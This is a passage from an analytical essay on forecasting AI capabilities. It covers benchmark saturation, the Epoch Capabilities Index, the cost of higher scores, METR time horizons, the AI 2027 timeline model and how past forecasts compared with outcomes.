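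Ordinary benchmarks lose their value even faster. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in open-source software, was a standard measure of coding ability in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

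The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to outlast any single benchmark by merging many of them. It builds on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 0.1, a model that gains 14 points of ability goes from 50% to 80% on a benchmark matched to its ability, but only from about 98% to 99.5% on one it has nearly mastered. Near the top of a benchmark, a few faulty questions can hide the whole gain. The index therefore regularly needs harder tests, each linked to the old ones.

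Epoch AI found that the top score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year.

METR's horizon grew exponentially over the same period. The two results are compatible because an index point is not a fixed amount of ability. In the example above, each 14-point increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so claims that AI is accelerating or slowing down are shaky. This is a strong objection to relying heavily on the shape of a curve, but a weaker one to forecasting when AI will reach a particular score.

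### The price of a higher score

Scores can also rise because developers and users spend more computation on each question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. But the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

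To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this equation with and without its last term:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α + β × years + γ × log(price)

Among models that offered the best score for their price, β on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, was 1.30 without the price term and 0.68 with it. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second, so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. Adding the price term made much less difference on competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified.

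The result depends on which models the regression includes. Among the seven that set a new record on GPQA-Diamond, adding price changed nothing. With so few models, and with costs rising over time, a regression can hardly separate the effect of price from that of time.

The rate at which prices fell also varied with the score. The lowest price for reaching the top score range on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the lowest price for reaching the bottom range fell only 1.7-fold a year. The data for SWE-bench Verified were too sparse to rule out no progress.

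Once an AI costs more per task than the person it would replace, raising its score through extra spending no longer makes automation worthwhile. A series of scores without prices leaves out this limit, as would a chart of processor speed without prices.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Neither measure weights its tasks by economic value. METR's earlier suites consisted mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer could score automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

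The November update added work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Progress was still clear, as METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

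In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark index scores to estimate 80% time horizons and compared them with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes in September 2026.

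If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 1.8 years at METR's October rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing. That would be worse for forecasters, because the benchmark would then have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong level. His evidence covers only June to October 2026, and his benchmark figures were converted from one scale to another. He also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length, so an 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this.

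### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes AI automating its own development within a few years. One of its timeline models extrapolated METR's 80% horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The forecasters started from a 15-minute horizon in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

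Each doubling in the second curve takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65), so the curve reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. It belongs to the same family as the power function that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing records.

The model's two main forecasters disagreed about the threshold. One chose tasks of 1.5 months and the other tasks of 10 years, an 80-fold difference in working hours. The choice of curve decides how much that disagreement matters:

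| Curve | Months until 1.5-month tasks | Months until 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

These calculations leave out a further acceleration that the model also included to account for AI's help with research. With that acceleration, even the model's "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially.

A 2025 critique by a computational physicist argued that nothing in the data favoured this curve. Two curves could fit METR's past results about equally well, yet by 2030 one would reach an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The model also originally treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was one of the numbers that most affected the forecast. When the critic ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters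 had put the speed-up from AI tools at 3–30%.

The forecasters had reasons to expect acceleration. They thought moving from one-month to two-month tasks might need fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, and that an AI better than people at everything might have no limit on task length. But they were unsure how far the second argument applied to the range they were forecasting. Neither argument yields a figure of 10%.

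### Checking the forecasts

Early results were below the fast curves. Readers in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with an *AI 2027* chart that showed four hours by the end of 2025. That comparison was partly unfair, because the chart was an illustration and one of the forecasters later agreed that it did not represent the forecasting model's output. *AI 2027*'s SWE-bench forecast was also too high. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August, but it was just over two hours (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*).

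By 2026, the more cautious forecasts were too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra expected a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
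| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified by end of August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario, 50% horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Seven-month doubling from early 2025, 50% horizon by November 2026 | 8 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, 50% horizon by end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About 40 hours by November |

The outcome is near the upper end of Cotra's range, which runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile. The November figures come from a different set of tasks, which makes the last two rows less certain. Even so, a fivefold error after 21 months is large for a trend that had looked smooth for six years.

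Other forecasters tried to model the causes of the trend. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model relates time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. Its forecasts still depend heavily on a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. When one reader set this parameter so that horizons grew exponentially with effective compute, the model's forecast for AI that could fully automate coding was 2042. The model therefore explains more about why progress might speed up or slow down, but it still relies on a judgement about the shape of the curve.

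Whitfill and colleagues assumed that horizon growth is proportional to growth in computing, so a slowdown in computing growth moved their forecast for month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving computing growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

Both of their dates now look late. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings beyond a 40-hour horizon. Horizons would reach that length in early 2028 if they doubled every seven months, as they used to, or in mid-2027 at the recent rate. This doesn't refute their main prediction, because the spending slowdown they assumed begins only around 2028. But they also assumed that horizons had grown at a constant rate, and their model may not include the cause of the faster growth since then.

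### A test still in progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index has already provided one good test of trend extrapolation. A forecaster in September 2024 who extended the 6-point yearly gain of non-reasoning models would have expected the record score to rise 13 points by November 2026. At the actual trend of 14 points a year, it would rise 30 points.

Even the faster trend may now be too slow. On November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the trend and the previous record of 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The five-point gain is about four months of progress at the trend rate.

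A structural break would show up as a steeper slope, which two high scores in one month can't establish. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss does not appear in Epoch AI's index or METR's own. In a December note, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output.

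Forecasters must also decide where to start the next extrapolation. Adding 14 points to the new record gives 188 for November 2027, while starting from the old trend line gives a lower figure. The gap may be only a few points, so even next year's record might not show which starting point was right.

### What a short series gains and loses

Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a rough idea of how much the shortness of these series costs. Without their correction for correlated shocks, and with K as the yearly volatility, the standard errors are:

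| Data available | Forecasting 3 years ahead | Forecasting 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.7K | 14.8K |
| 6 years | 2.1K | 9.3K |
| 156 years | 1.7K | 4.7K |

K would differ between a capability index and a computing price, so this comparison covers only the effect of series length. For a forecast of a few years, a short series is not much worse than a long one. Over 20 years, its error is two or three times as large as the long series' error, even if the growth rate never changes.

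The formula can't account for conditions that are absent from the data. METR's data cover a period of rapidly rising investment, with no long recession or lasting fall in spending on AI. Nordhaus's series spans wars, a depression and several kinds of machine, so it gives some idea of how abruptly technical progress can change. But it measures the price of arithmetic, and a sudden change in that price need not produce a similar change in what AI can do.

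Capability series have a clear advantage in that disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date less. The 80-fold disagreement between the *AI 2027* forecasters shifts the date by about 2.2 years at METR's October doubling time, while the range in Cotra's training requirements shifted it by 20 years or more, even at tenfold growth. The narrower range is useful only if progress on longer benchmark tasks brings AI closer to doing real work, and Naam's comparison gives good reason to doubt that benchmark performance and the ability to do real work advance at the same pace.
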